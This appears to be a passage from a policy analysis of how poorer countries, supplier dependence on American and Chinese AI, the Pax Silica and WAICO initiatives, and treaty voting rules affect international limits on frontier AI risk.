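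Income does not fully explain how concerned people are about AI. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of respondents in Brazil were more concerned, much as in the United States and Italy. In South Korea, which is far richer than Brazil, only 16% were more concerned.

The questions behind these figures concern AI in general, so the answers may not reflect attitudes to catastrophic thresholds. If they do, involving poorer countries would bring in publics less inclined to demand strict limits. But a Brazilian who is nervous about AI may be thinking of a lost job or a faked video, and an Indonesian who is excited about translation apps could still be horrified by a model that helps someone make a virus. People can also like the technology and want rules for it. Latvia's delegate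 in Geneva said that seven in ten people worldwide want stricter regulation of AI, a much larger share than the roughly one in three who were more concerned than excited in Pew's typical country.

In many poorer countries, Ipsos's online panels also overrepresent city-dwellers, graduates and well-off people, who are the most likely to use AI at work and to profit from it. A farmer who has never used a chatbot might be less excited about AI, or might have no opinion.

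Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did separate the two kinds of fear, but only among Americans and Britons. A more useful survey would ask people in Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil about a specific trade-off, such as whether a company should withhold a model that could help build a biological weapon if withholding it would also delay a cheaper malaria drug by a year.

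## Dependence on American and Chinese technology

Most non-frontier states get their AI from American or Chinese companies. If a supplier's government opposes a limit on frontier AI, a customer state that supports the limit may worry about losing its next shipment of chips or its access to the next model. It might then take a laxer position in public than its own interests would suggest, which would make its speeches and votes a poor guide to what it wants.

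### What a supplier could take away

Suppliers could withdraw some layers of AI technology within hours and others hardly at all.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What happens if they withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers, especially Nvidia | No new chips arrive, but delivered ones keep working |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Customers lose rented computing power |
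| Closed models | American companies | Access can stop the same day |
| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese companies | No new versions appear, but downloaded copies keep working |
| Applications | Local and foreign companies | The effect depends on the model underneath |
| Finance | Cloud companies, investment funds, American agencies | New projects stall |

Most of the money is private. Google has committed $15 billion over five years to an AI hub in India, Microsoft will invest $17.5 billion there over four years, and Amazon plans to spend $35 billion on its Indian business by 2030, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). IANS's *AI security* (2026) reported that the US government's aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama is worth $50 million.

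Chinese companies dominate open-weight models. Their models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Zhang's *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in one week of October and American models processed 19 trillion, according to Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026).

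These figures come from Chinese state media, which have a reason to publicise them, although the underlying data are from Hugging Face and OpenRouter. They also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. They measure what developers build on, which may differ from what ministries and hospitals use.

Political alliances don't seem to determine whose AI models a country's developers build on. South Korea is an American ally, yet Ma reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026) that 49.3% of the models its developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were adapted from Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023. American models were the basis for 35.9%.

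A government risks less by annoying Beijing when its companies run downloaded copies of Qwen than by annoying Washington when its ministries rent Claude. A country that relies on Qwen still needs chips to run it and would fall behind without new versions. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought commercial pressure was already making Chinese developers less open.

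### How dependence could change a position

A supplier could make support for its policies an explicit condition of a sale. Even without such a condition, a government might keep quiet because it expects retaliation, or oppose a limit because its own companies profit from the supplier's business.

Only the first two would make a government's stated position differ from its interest. If Malaysia opposed a training cap because the cap would empty its data centres, it would be stating its interest accurately. The United Arab Emirates took the AI companies G42, Core42 and MGX to an American AI summit in June 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A state with companies like these can see the advantages of faster growth in AI without being threatened.

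Fear of retaliation is the hardest to observe because it can influence a government without anyone making a threat. Even a weak fear can keep a government quiet. In the earlier invented example, a training cap was worth a net 3 percentage points of growth to the poorer country, and a chip embargo reduced its growth by 4 points. If the country's vote has a 1% chance of deciding whether the cap passes, voting yes is worth 0.03 points on average. A 0.75% chance that the vote provokes an embargo would cancel that out.

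Countries are harder to deter when they act together. If a bloc has a 50% chance of deciding the outcome, joining it is worth 1.5 points to each member, and the chance of an embargo would have to reach 37.5% to deter them. A supplier would also find it much harder to punish a hundred customers than one.

Dependence pushes a government towards its supplier's position on limits, which may be strict or lax. The United States backed shared thresholds at Seoul in 2024, so a country that wanted to please Washington had a reason to back them too. By 2026, the same country would have had a reason to drop them. If every dependent state followed its supplier, adding these states to a negotiation would leave the threshold roughly where the American and Chinese governments would have set it alone.

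A supplier that wanted a strict limit could use other countries' dependence on its technology to enforce it. G42 has proposed a system that continuously tracks where American chips are and who uses them, so that Washington will trust the company with more chips. The same records could be used to check whether a data centre was doing a forbidden training run.

### What the American programmes ask for

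The American AI Exports Program offers other countries packages of chips, cloud computing and models. The Commerce Department runs the main gateway for these exports, the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. In November, EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the programme could include more than two dozen companies, among them Nvidia and possibly Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

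How much leverage this gives Washington depends on whether the exports need its help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Washington gains little leverage by threatening to withdraw support from such deals, but far more by threatening to refuse an export licence.

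Seven countries launched Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, in December 2025, and 25 had signed its declaration by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Ten members joined at the June summit in Washington: five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), Kazakhstan in Central Asia, the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands.

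Signatories to the *Pax Silica Declaration* agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models, and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration has no clause on how members should regulate AI and sets no safety limit. It also doesn't define a trusted partner, so a government could fear losing that status if it supported the wrong treaty.

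At the summit, the United States and 34 other states also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which does mention regulation. Under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", the signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment. They "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people can test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted" AI, and they want more innovation in both open and closed models.

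MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, but the statement does not rule out strict regulation. A government could argue that testing frontier models for dangerous abilities is part of making AI secure. It would have more trouble reconciling the statement with a cap on training, which would restrict both innovation and investment.

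The wording seems to have softened since February, when India and the United States signed a two-country version. The Lokmat Times quoted Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, as saying then that both sides pledged to "adopt and mainstream" such regulation. The June signatories merely support its adoption.

Helberg wanted people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology", according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). A small country that hopes to benefit from Pax Silica could reasonably conclude that its organisers would dislike a ceiling on frontier AI, even if the signed texts allow one.

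But most members have received little they could lose. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but finds few tangible results so far. Panama has its $50 million package, and the Philippines is to host an industrial hub. The pact's influence on the other Latin American members and Kazakhstan probably depends on what they hope to get.

The US government's written conditions concern smuggling. In its November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. The rule does not mention their AI laws or UN votes. No public document from these programmes makes access to American AI depend on opposing a catastrophic threshold.

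### The June cut-off

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly foreign access to American models can end. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were subject to export controls everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

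The Commerce Department's order forced a worldwide shutdown of the Anthropic models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance.

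The stated reason for this limit on the spread of AI was security. It applied to Britain and Japan as much as to countries that had quarrelled with Washington, so it did not punish any government for its opinions. It is therefore good evidence that the United States is able and willing to cut off foreign users, but no evidence that it would do so over a vote.

When the 34 foreign governments signed a statement about expanding AI at the Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June, American rules barred their citizens from two of the most advanced American models. In February, Helberg had promised to say no to "weaponised dependency", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). Tanner and colleagues reported that by late July many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to frontier models.

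The cut-off probably made governments more afraid of losing access, but it also gave them less reason to obey. Suppose a loyal government has a 10% chance of being cut off and an outspoken one has a 10.5% chance. Speaking out raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points, less than the 0.75 needed to deter the poorer country in the example above.

Singapore's experience was similar. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, and in November it was one of ten countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Within days, the American chip rule put Singapore on the list of places that need a licence. Siding with Washington can also annoy China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science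 and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of forming an exclusive small circle.

### States that joined and spoke anyway

Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica at a summit in late June. Less than two weeks later, El Salvador's UN ambassador co-chaired the UN dialogue in Geneva, and Costa Rica co-chaired its session on safe AI. Membership didn't stop either country from working on AI safety at the UN, even though the US government rejects global governance of AI. But neither asked for a limit on frontier capabilities, so their conduct doesn't show what would happen if a supplier's main interests were at stake.

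Bahrain is a somewhat better counterexample. Its ambassador signed the June statement, although the country was not a member of Pax Silica, and its minister still raised a possible AI treaty at Geneva in July. But a study that might lead to a treaty is only a small provocation.

The EU has gone much further. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026) and still imposes binding duties on American developers. It postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, but its duties for the most capable models are separate. The EU can do this because the dependence is mutual. American companies want its customers and chipmakers need Dutch machines, whereas Costa Rica has no comparable leverage over them.

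The votes on autonomous weapons test this mechanism on more states. When the United States switched from yes to no in 2025, support fell by only five votes, although many of the countries that still voted yes buy American weapons and rely on American software. If fear of a supplier usually decided such votes, far more of them should have switched. But the United States had little reason to punish countries for supporting a call for further talks that was going to pass by 151 votes. It would have more reason to punish support for a binding cap on American AI companies.

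Governments also answer to people at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against the planned Pax Silica hub, which would cover about 3,000 football fields. They were objecting to a local project, so the protest is weak evidence about frontier risk, but it does suggest that a government can lose votes by staying too close to a supplier.

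### What a state does after losing access

A country that has already lost access has less to fear from speaking out. It also gains less from frontier AI, so it should tolerate less risk. In Jones's model, the country at a tenth of American consumption would accept an annual extinction risk of 2.70%. If a cut-off reduced its benefit share to a fifth, it would accept 0.54%, about a third of the American limit.

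Carrying out a threat could therefore produce the opposite of what the supplier wanted, at least on training caps. The excluded country would presumably object even more strongly to chip controls and restrictions on open models.

This tightening depends on the country having no substitute, however. If Chinese open models preserved 80% of the benefit, the country would still accept a risk of 2.16%, well above the American 1.67%. Tanner and colleagues report that several companies are already turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. If a country relies on Chinese models, a ban on publishing powerful models would leave it without a fallback if the events of June happened again. Its experience with one supplier could make it both stricter about training and laxer about open weights.

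So far, governments have reacted by wanting their own AI. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen calling the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, recalls that distrust of American technology outlasted the reforms that followed. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) warns that foreign governments will learn not to rely on American AI.

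Kerry reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, though many of these must have begun before June. Most of the projects will probably never reach the frontier. But a government that has paid for its own model has a domestic developer to protect, and it may be less willing to accept a training cap than when the cap affected only foreign companies.

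## China's diplomacy towards developing countries

Sixteen days after the United States restored foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the timing was partly luck, but the American restrictions probably helped China. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, suggests in its collection of expert views, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), that Washington's rapid policy changes may make China look like the more predictable partner.

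WAICO matters for thresholds because China, one of the two governments that could enforce a limit on frontier developers, is a member, and because every member will have a vote.

### What China offers and what it wants

At the UN, China has presented AI mainly as a development issue. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, data and computing power that countries need to use AI. China and Zambia then started a Group of Friends, an informal caucus of diplomats, to promote capacity-building.

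The policy behind this diplomacy is the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. China (2025) reproduces the initiative in a submission to a UN commission, where it describes AI's risks as hard to predict and wants governments to give development and security equal weight. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai says the work has since been moving from principles to institutions, training and projects.

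President Xi Jinping described some of those projects when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. According to CEIAS, he promised AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI weather-warning system. He also urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and presented China as a supplier of international public goods. None of the reported promises would restrict a frontier model, and a poor country could use everything on offer however frontier AI developed.

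China is less explicit about what it wants in return. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the collection, says that Xi's call for "true multilateralism" serves to justify parallel institutions led by China. He expects WAICO to make China's approach seem normal, so that members promote it in more influential forums. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that China also describes American export controls on chips and model weights as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony.

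### WAICO's members and mandate

The original signatories to the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

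WAICO membership does not require a country to choose between China and the United States. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) has analysed the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes:

- develop and apply AI that puts people first and is available to everyone
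- expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI
- narrow the gap between countries by widening access to AI technologies and services
- address AI's risks, challenges and impacts together, and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

The last of these goes further than the New Delhi Declaration, which never mentions risk, but it doesn't single out catastrophic risk or call for thresholds. The agreement gives more space to access, and the phrase "non-discriminatory" is hard to reconcile with chip controls that depend on the buyer's country. It covers only civilian AI, so a government's own weapons programmes would fall outside it.

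In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 孙 and 周 (2026) reported for Xinhua that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will respect each other as sovereign equals, and that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. This wording doesn't rule out a limit on models that help build pathogens, since a government could argue that such a limit is necessary. But it was evidently meant to reassure governments that joining would restrict them little.

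孙 and 周 also list the organisation's three priorities, in order: capacity-building, practical cooperation in technology and industry (including open-source AI), and support for the UN and a fairer system of global governance. Addressing risk is one of the four purposes in the agreement but is not among these priorities.

### A vote that China could lose

WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council in which every member sits. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend.

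Fourteen of the 29 original signatories could pass a decision, because the quorum is 20 and decisions need a two-thirds majority. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but two thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13. With 38 members, the quorum rises to 26 and the required majority to 18, so 18 governments, fewer than half the membership, could outvote China if only 26 attended. Abstentions could lower the required majority further.

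That gives non-frontier states an unusual amount of formal power over a frontier one. If WAICO adopted a limit and China enforced it, the limit would apply to the makers of about a third of 2025's notable AI models. Under the American programmes, by contrast, partner countries get access to technology but no vote on what American companies may build.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding principles without a separate treaty, but this power may turn out to be mostly theoretical. The functions in the agreement are much milder. WAICO is to match suppliers with customers, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, share good practices, and encourage open-source development. None of these functions would let it stop a training run. China could also leave with a year's notice, and few members would want to provoke the country that hosts WAICO and supplies most of what they joined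 for.

WAICO's funding could add to China's influence. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, but WAICO may also accept funds from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the funds do not distort its work. Chinese AI developers could therefore help fund an organisation that coordinates the rules they follow.

None of these arrangements was in effect when China ratified the agreement. It takes effect after three ratifications, so in early November it still needed two more.

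### What China says about severe risk

China's own documents deal with severe risk more directly than WAICO's agreement. The 2023 initiative calls on governments to keep AI under human control and to stop terrorists from misusing it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, includes principles for preventing loss of control. The framework is guidance rather than law, and China's binding rules deal mainly with everyday services, for instance by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

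Chinese frameworks also require developers to report serious incidents quickly, according to GCSP. This requirement, the tier at 10²⁶ FLOP and the Shanghai AI Lab's pre-release tests make China's approach resemble the Western one, at least on paper.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* sets out at greater length how China's AI specialists balance development and risk. It is dated November 2025 and so describes WAICO as a proposal, although it reached a preprint server only in November 2026. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published it. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which develop AI models, and academics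 from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia. The paper is not a government document, but the members of its writing group were hardly outsiders, since all of them came from the conference or Chinese research institutions.

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) treat safety and equal development as parts of one problem. They cover safety, including the prevention of major global risks, in one chapter and equal development in a later one. They argue that no country can contain AI's risks alone because those risks cross borders, and that export controls leave everyone less protected by reducing other countries' ability and willingness to take part in safety work.

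This argument has some merit, since a government without chips or engineers can't test a frontier model, and one that has just lost access may not want to help the country that cut it off. But the argument is also convenient for China, whose companies are the main target of American controls. The paper also says that the controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. If that is right, they have probably weakened other countries' safety work less than the paper suggests.

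### The protocol with the United States

China is also discussing severe risk with the United States. GCSP treats their protocol on keeping advanced models from terrorists as a sign of convergence, but the protocol was only a plan when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in May 2026.

Developing countries would have good reason to support such a protocol because it would restrict models based on how hazardous they are, rather than restricting buyers based on their country. It could keep a model from terrorists while still allowing hospitals to use it.

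Open-weight models undermine the protocol because the people it is meant to exclude can download them. China could not honour such a protocol for long while its companies published every model they made. Yet open models are a large part of what China offers developing countries. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, believes that China wants to make open-weight systems the global default. The two policies have been compatible so far only to the extent that the published models were not dangerous enough to matter.

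Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. A developer that offered such a model to users but kept its weights private would still need better safeguards to keep terrorists from using it.

### Gathering votes or putting risk on the agenda

China's diplomacy could loosen limits if its main purpose is to gather support for development and against outside controls. Blablová expects WAICO to build "a standing constituency" for China's positions at the UN and to open markets for Chinese AI. WAICO's priorities and the promise of no unnecessary constraints fit that description.

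The 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, so China would need many other votes to pass a resolution. Under consensus, it could block a text alone. Support from the other 37 members would mainly make a refusal look less like self-interest and more like solidarity with the Global South.

The effect also depends on which limits those governments help to loosen. If WAICO's members voted to condemn chip controls, the United States would probably ignore them and keep its thresholds for biological weapons and automated research unchanged. A campaign to protect open weights regardless of a model's capabilities would be more dangerous. Non-frontier states could support it sincerely, since open models are their best protection against being cut off again.

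More hopefully, WAICO could become a place where developing countries discuss severe risk with a government able to act on it, which the agreement's fourth purpose would allow. In July, China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation whose eight areas of work include security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. The same month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Blablová sees a benefit for safety if WAICO encourages more rigorous testing of Chinese models, which are spreading quickly in the countries it serves.

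Some members have signed stronger language than China has. Kenya and Indonesia both supported the Seoul ministers' plan in 2024 to identify thresholds for severe risks, and China did not. Neither country is known to have raised that plan in Shanghai, which would mean asking China, the host, to go further than it has.

### No evidence yet separates the two

So far there is no good evidence that WAICO membership has moved any government towards stricter or looser thresholds. The organisation is too new to have had much effect, and the records that might show one also have problems.

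The General Assembly adopted China's capacity-building resolution without a vote, so there is no voting pattern to study. The votes on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025 came before WAICO existed. Russia and Belarus, both founding members of WAICO, opposed the resolutions each time, so joining cannot have caused their opposition to limits on military technology.

**Joint statements.** Before WAICO existed, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan, issued a statement on AI. In the text published in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, they call for respect for sovereignty, a balance between development and security, and coordination of members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO's agreement describes one of the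 organisation's functions in almost the same terms as this call for coordination. At least nine of the group's ten members later signed the agreement. If they repeat these phrases in 2027, they will only be restating their earlier position.

Nine days before signing in Shanghai as a founding member of WAICO, Indonesia told the Geneva dialogue that capacity should come before compliance. Pakistan, another founding member, objected at the same meeting to a few states and companies defining safety for everyone. Both positions suit China, but they did not originate with WAICO. Brazil's president said in February that China's proposed organisation could not match the UN's universality, yet Brazil joined it in July. Brazil may have warmed to the organisation, or it may have seen no conflict between it and the UN. Its decision to join does not show how dangerous Brazil thinks a model may become.

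A fair test would compare members with similar countries that did not join, before and after July 2026, on a question where China and most developing countries had previously disagreed. Even then, countries that chose to join may have been moving towards China anyway.

Compared with the baseline, broader participation is somewhat more likely to loosen thresholds than to tighten them for now. China is already negotiating with the United States about terrorists' access to advanced models. If WAICO endorsed the result, it would add signatures to a limit the two powers had set without it. Members could loosen that limit just by insisting on the open models China has promised them, but to tighten it they would have to ask China for more than it was prepared to accept on its own.

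The conflict would arise in practice if Chinese testers found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The Chinese government could tell the developer to keep the weights private. WAICO's members would then have to decide whether to treat that decision as a broken promise or ask for the same test on the next model.

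## How negotiating rules turn many positions into one threshold

WAICO's members could in theory outvote China, but most international bodies look for a text that everyone will sign. A government's influence then depends less on how many others share its view than on whether it is the last one holding out.

### The least willing party

Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, worked out the consequence in a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. If states can regulate something only when all the significant parties agree, and each judges the proposal purely by its own gains and losses, their agreement will go no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Keener states sign anyway, because a weak rule is better for them than none. This is known as the law of the least ambitious program. The New Delhi Declaration, which required nothing of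 the United States, fits it well.

One limit of the law is that states sometimes vote, as Hovi and Sprinz (2006) note in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. But in the database of environmental agreements they cite, states decided by unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases, although the treaties formally required this in only 47%. Governments evidently dislike outvoting each other even when the rules allow it, so WAICO's two-thirds rule could go largely unused.

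Underdal qualified this in 1998, noting that only a party the others cannot do without has a veto in practice. The United States repudiated the Kyoto Protocol, and the other parties brought it into force anyway. A limit on frontier AI, however, would need the United States, because American institutions produce more than half of the notable models.

### Five governments and a newcomer

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Each government has a maximum annual risk of catastrophe that it would let any one country's developers run, and it refuses any stricter limit. The maximum is 3% for frontier state A and 2% for frontier state B. For non-frontier states C, D and E, it is 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%. For F, a possible newcomer, it is 4%.

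| Who decides | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Consensus | 3% |
| A, B, C, D and E | Consensus | 3% |
| A, B, C, D, E and F | Consensus | 4% |
| A, B, C, D and E | Two-thirds majority | 2% |
| A, B, C, D and E | Simple majority | 1.5% |

Under consensus, A decides the threshold whether or not the stricter states C, D and E take part. Adding F can loosen it, because F can hold out for 4%. So when governments negotiate a new limit by consensus, newcomers can never tighten it, and they can loosen it only if one of them is less willing to accept a strict limit than the least willing frontier state.

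A simple majority sets the limit at 1.5%, because C, D and E can pass it together. But A can leave. If A's developers then run a 3% risk while B's obey the limit, the combined risk is about 4.5% a year, compared with about 5% without a treaty and 3% with full compliance. The treaty would then reduce the total risk by only a tenth, even though its limit is half of A's number. B would also have preferred a laxer limit, and if it leaves too, the treaty restrains nobody who could cause the catastrophe. Some strict treaties do exist without one of their main targets, such as the Cartagena Protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms, which the United States never joined.

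F also has less power to loosen the limit than it appears to have in the table. If F has no developers, the other five can sign at 3% without it and lose very little. A reluctant newcomer has leverage only if the others need it, perhaps because it hosts large data centres or makes equipment that chip factories depend on, and most non-frontier states do neither.

Once a limit is in force, a consensus rule can help preserve it. Suppose A and B had agreed on 1.5% by consensus, and elections then led both governments to favor 3%. They could rewrite the treaty if they were its only members, but if E were also a member, it could block the change. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions at the start, but afterwards any one of them could block their removal. Strict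 non-frontier states might therefore do more to preserve an AI limit than to obtain one. A treaty would also be harder to revise than a company's own policy, though a frontier state that disliked it enough could still withdraw.

### Who is least willing in 2026

Among frontier states, the United States is clearly the most opposed to international control of AI. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He repeated the point on 19 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, President Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

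China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that twenty states, including Germany and Canada, called for such a body the day before Trump's speech to the General Assembly. The United States did not join them. Gold (2026) calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

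China gives up little by being open to limits while the United States is certain to refuse them, so nobody knows what limit China would actually sign. Still, a new participant would hold back a consensus more than the United States already does only if it were very reluctant to accept limits.

Russia is the most likely candidate. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, and in November the United States opposed binding rules there while Russia stalled the talks, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). Chesterman observes that states more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments in those talks. If the same is true of frontier AI, the least willing state will usually be one with frontier developers, so inviting states without them will usually leave a consensus limit unchanged.

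Adding countries to a consensus negotiation on AI would barely weaken the result today, because the United States wants so little. That could change with the American government. If a later administration wanted a strict limit, the least willing party might be China, Russia or a latecomer with ambitions of its own, such as the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, for example, the United States still supported further talks on autonomous weapons while Russia opposed them, so a consensus negotiation on those weapons would then have had to satisfy Russia.

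In the example, A's figure was 3% however many states took part, but a real government's position may depend on who is involved. Trump seems to object mainly to who would set the limit. In Shenzhen he also said that AI has some bad elements that need careful management, and his administration has planned a protocol with China on keeping advanced models from terrorists. He might accept a rule in that protocol and refuse the same rule from a UN conference. A wider forum could then lose a limit that the two governments would have agreed on, even if every newcomer wanted a stricter one.

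### Whether small groups go deeper

If large groups are so hard to move, the obvious remedy is to start with a small one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that agreements that begin with a few members and expand over time tend to end up "deeper" (requiring more of their members) than agreements that begin with many.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that share a body of water. The states differ in how much pollution they want to allow, and a simple majority sets one level for all of them. If all eleven vote, the sixth strictest state gets the level it wants. If only the five strictest form a group, the third strictest does. The group can admit other states later, as they come to share its view.

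The argument assumes that the founders are the states most willing to accept strict limits. For frontier AI, the United States and China have the most control over the danger, and one of them is the least willing government. The twenty states that called for an oversight body are willing, but Germany and Canada have no frontier developers to restrain. In the invented example, a club of C, D and E would vote for a 1% limit that applied to no one. Such a club could still help if developers wanted to enter its market, as they do the EU's.

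Gilligan replies that broader membership makes a treaty shallower only when every member must adopt the same policy. He models five states that negotiate separate pollution levels. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. The table shows what they agree on with and without the fifth state. The proposer, which drafts the treaty, gets much better terms than the three otherwise similar members.

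| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of three other members | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state makes the smallest proportional cut, but three of the others agree to cut more in exchange for it. Excluding the reluctant state would leave the agreement with fewer members and smaller cuts. Gilligan gets this result partly by assuming that no treaty exists until every invited state accepts. The reluctant state would be better off outside a treaty among the others, because it would get cleaner water without making any cuts itself.

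How far this applies to AI depends on what the members agree to do. A single capability threshold for every developer is a uniform policy, so it produces the trade-off. Reporting requirements, inspections and compliance dates can differ from state to state, so a government that objects to them can get weaker terms without weakening everyone else's.

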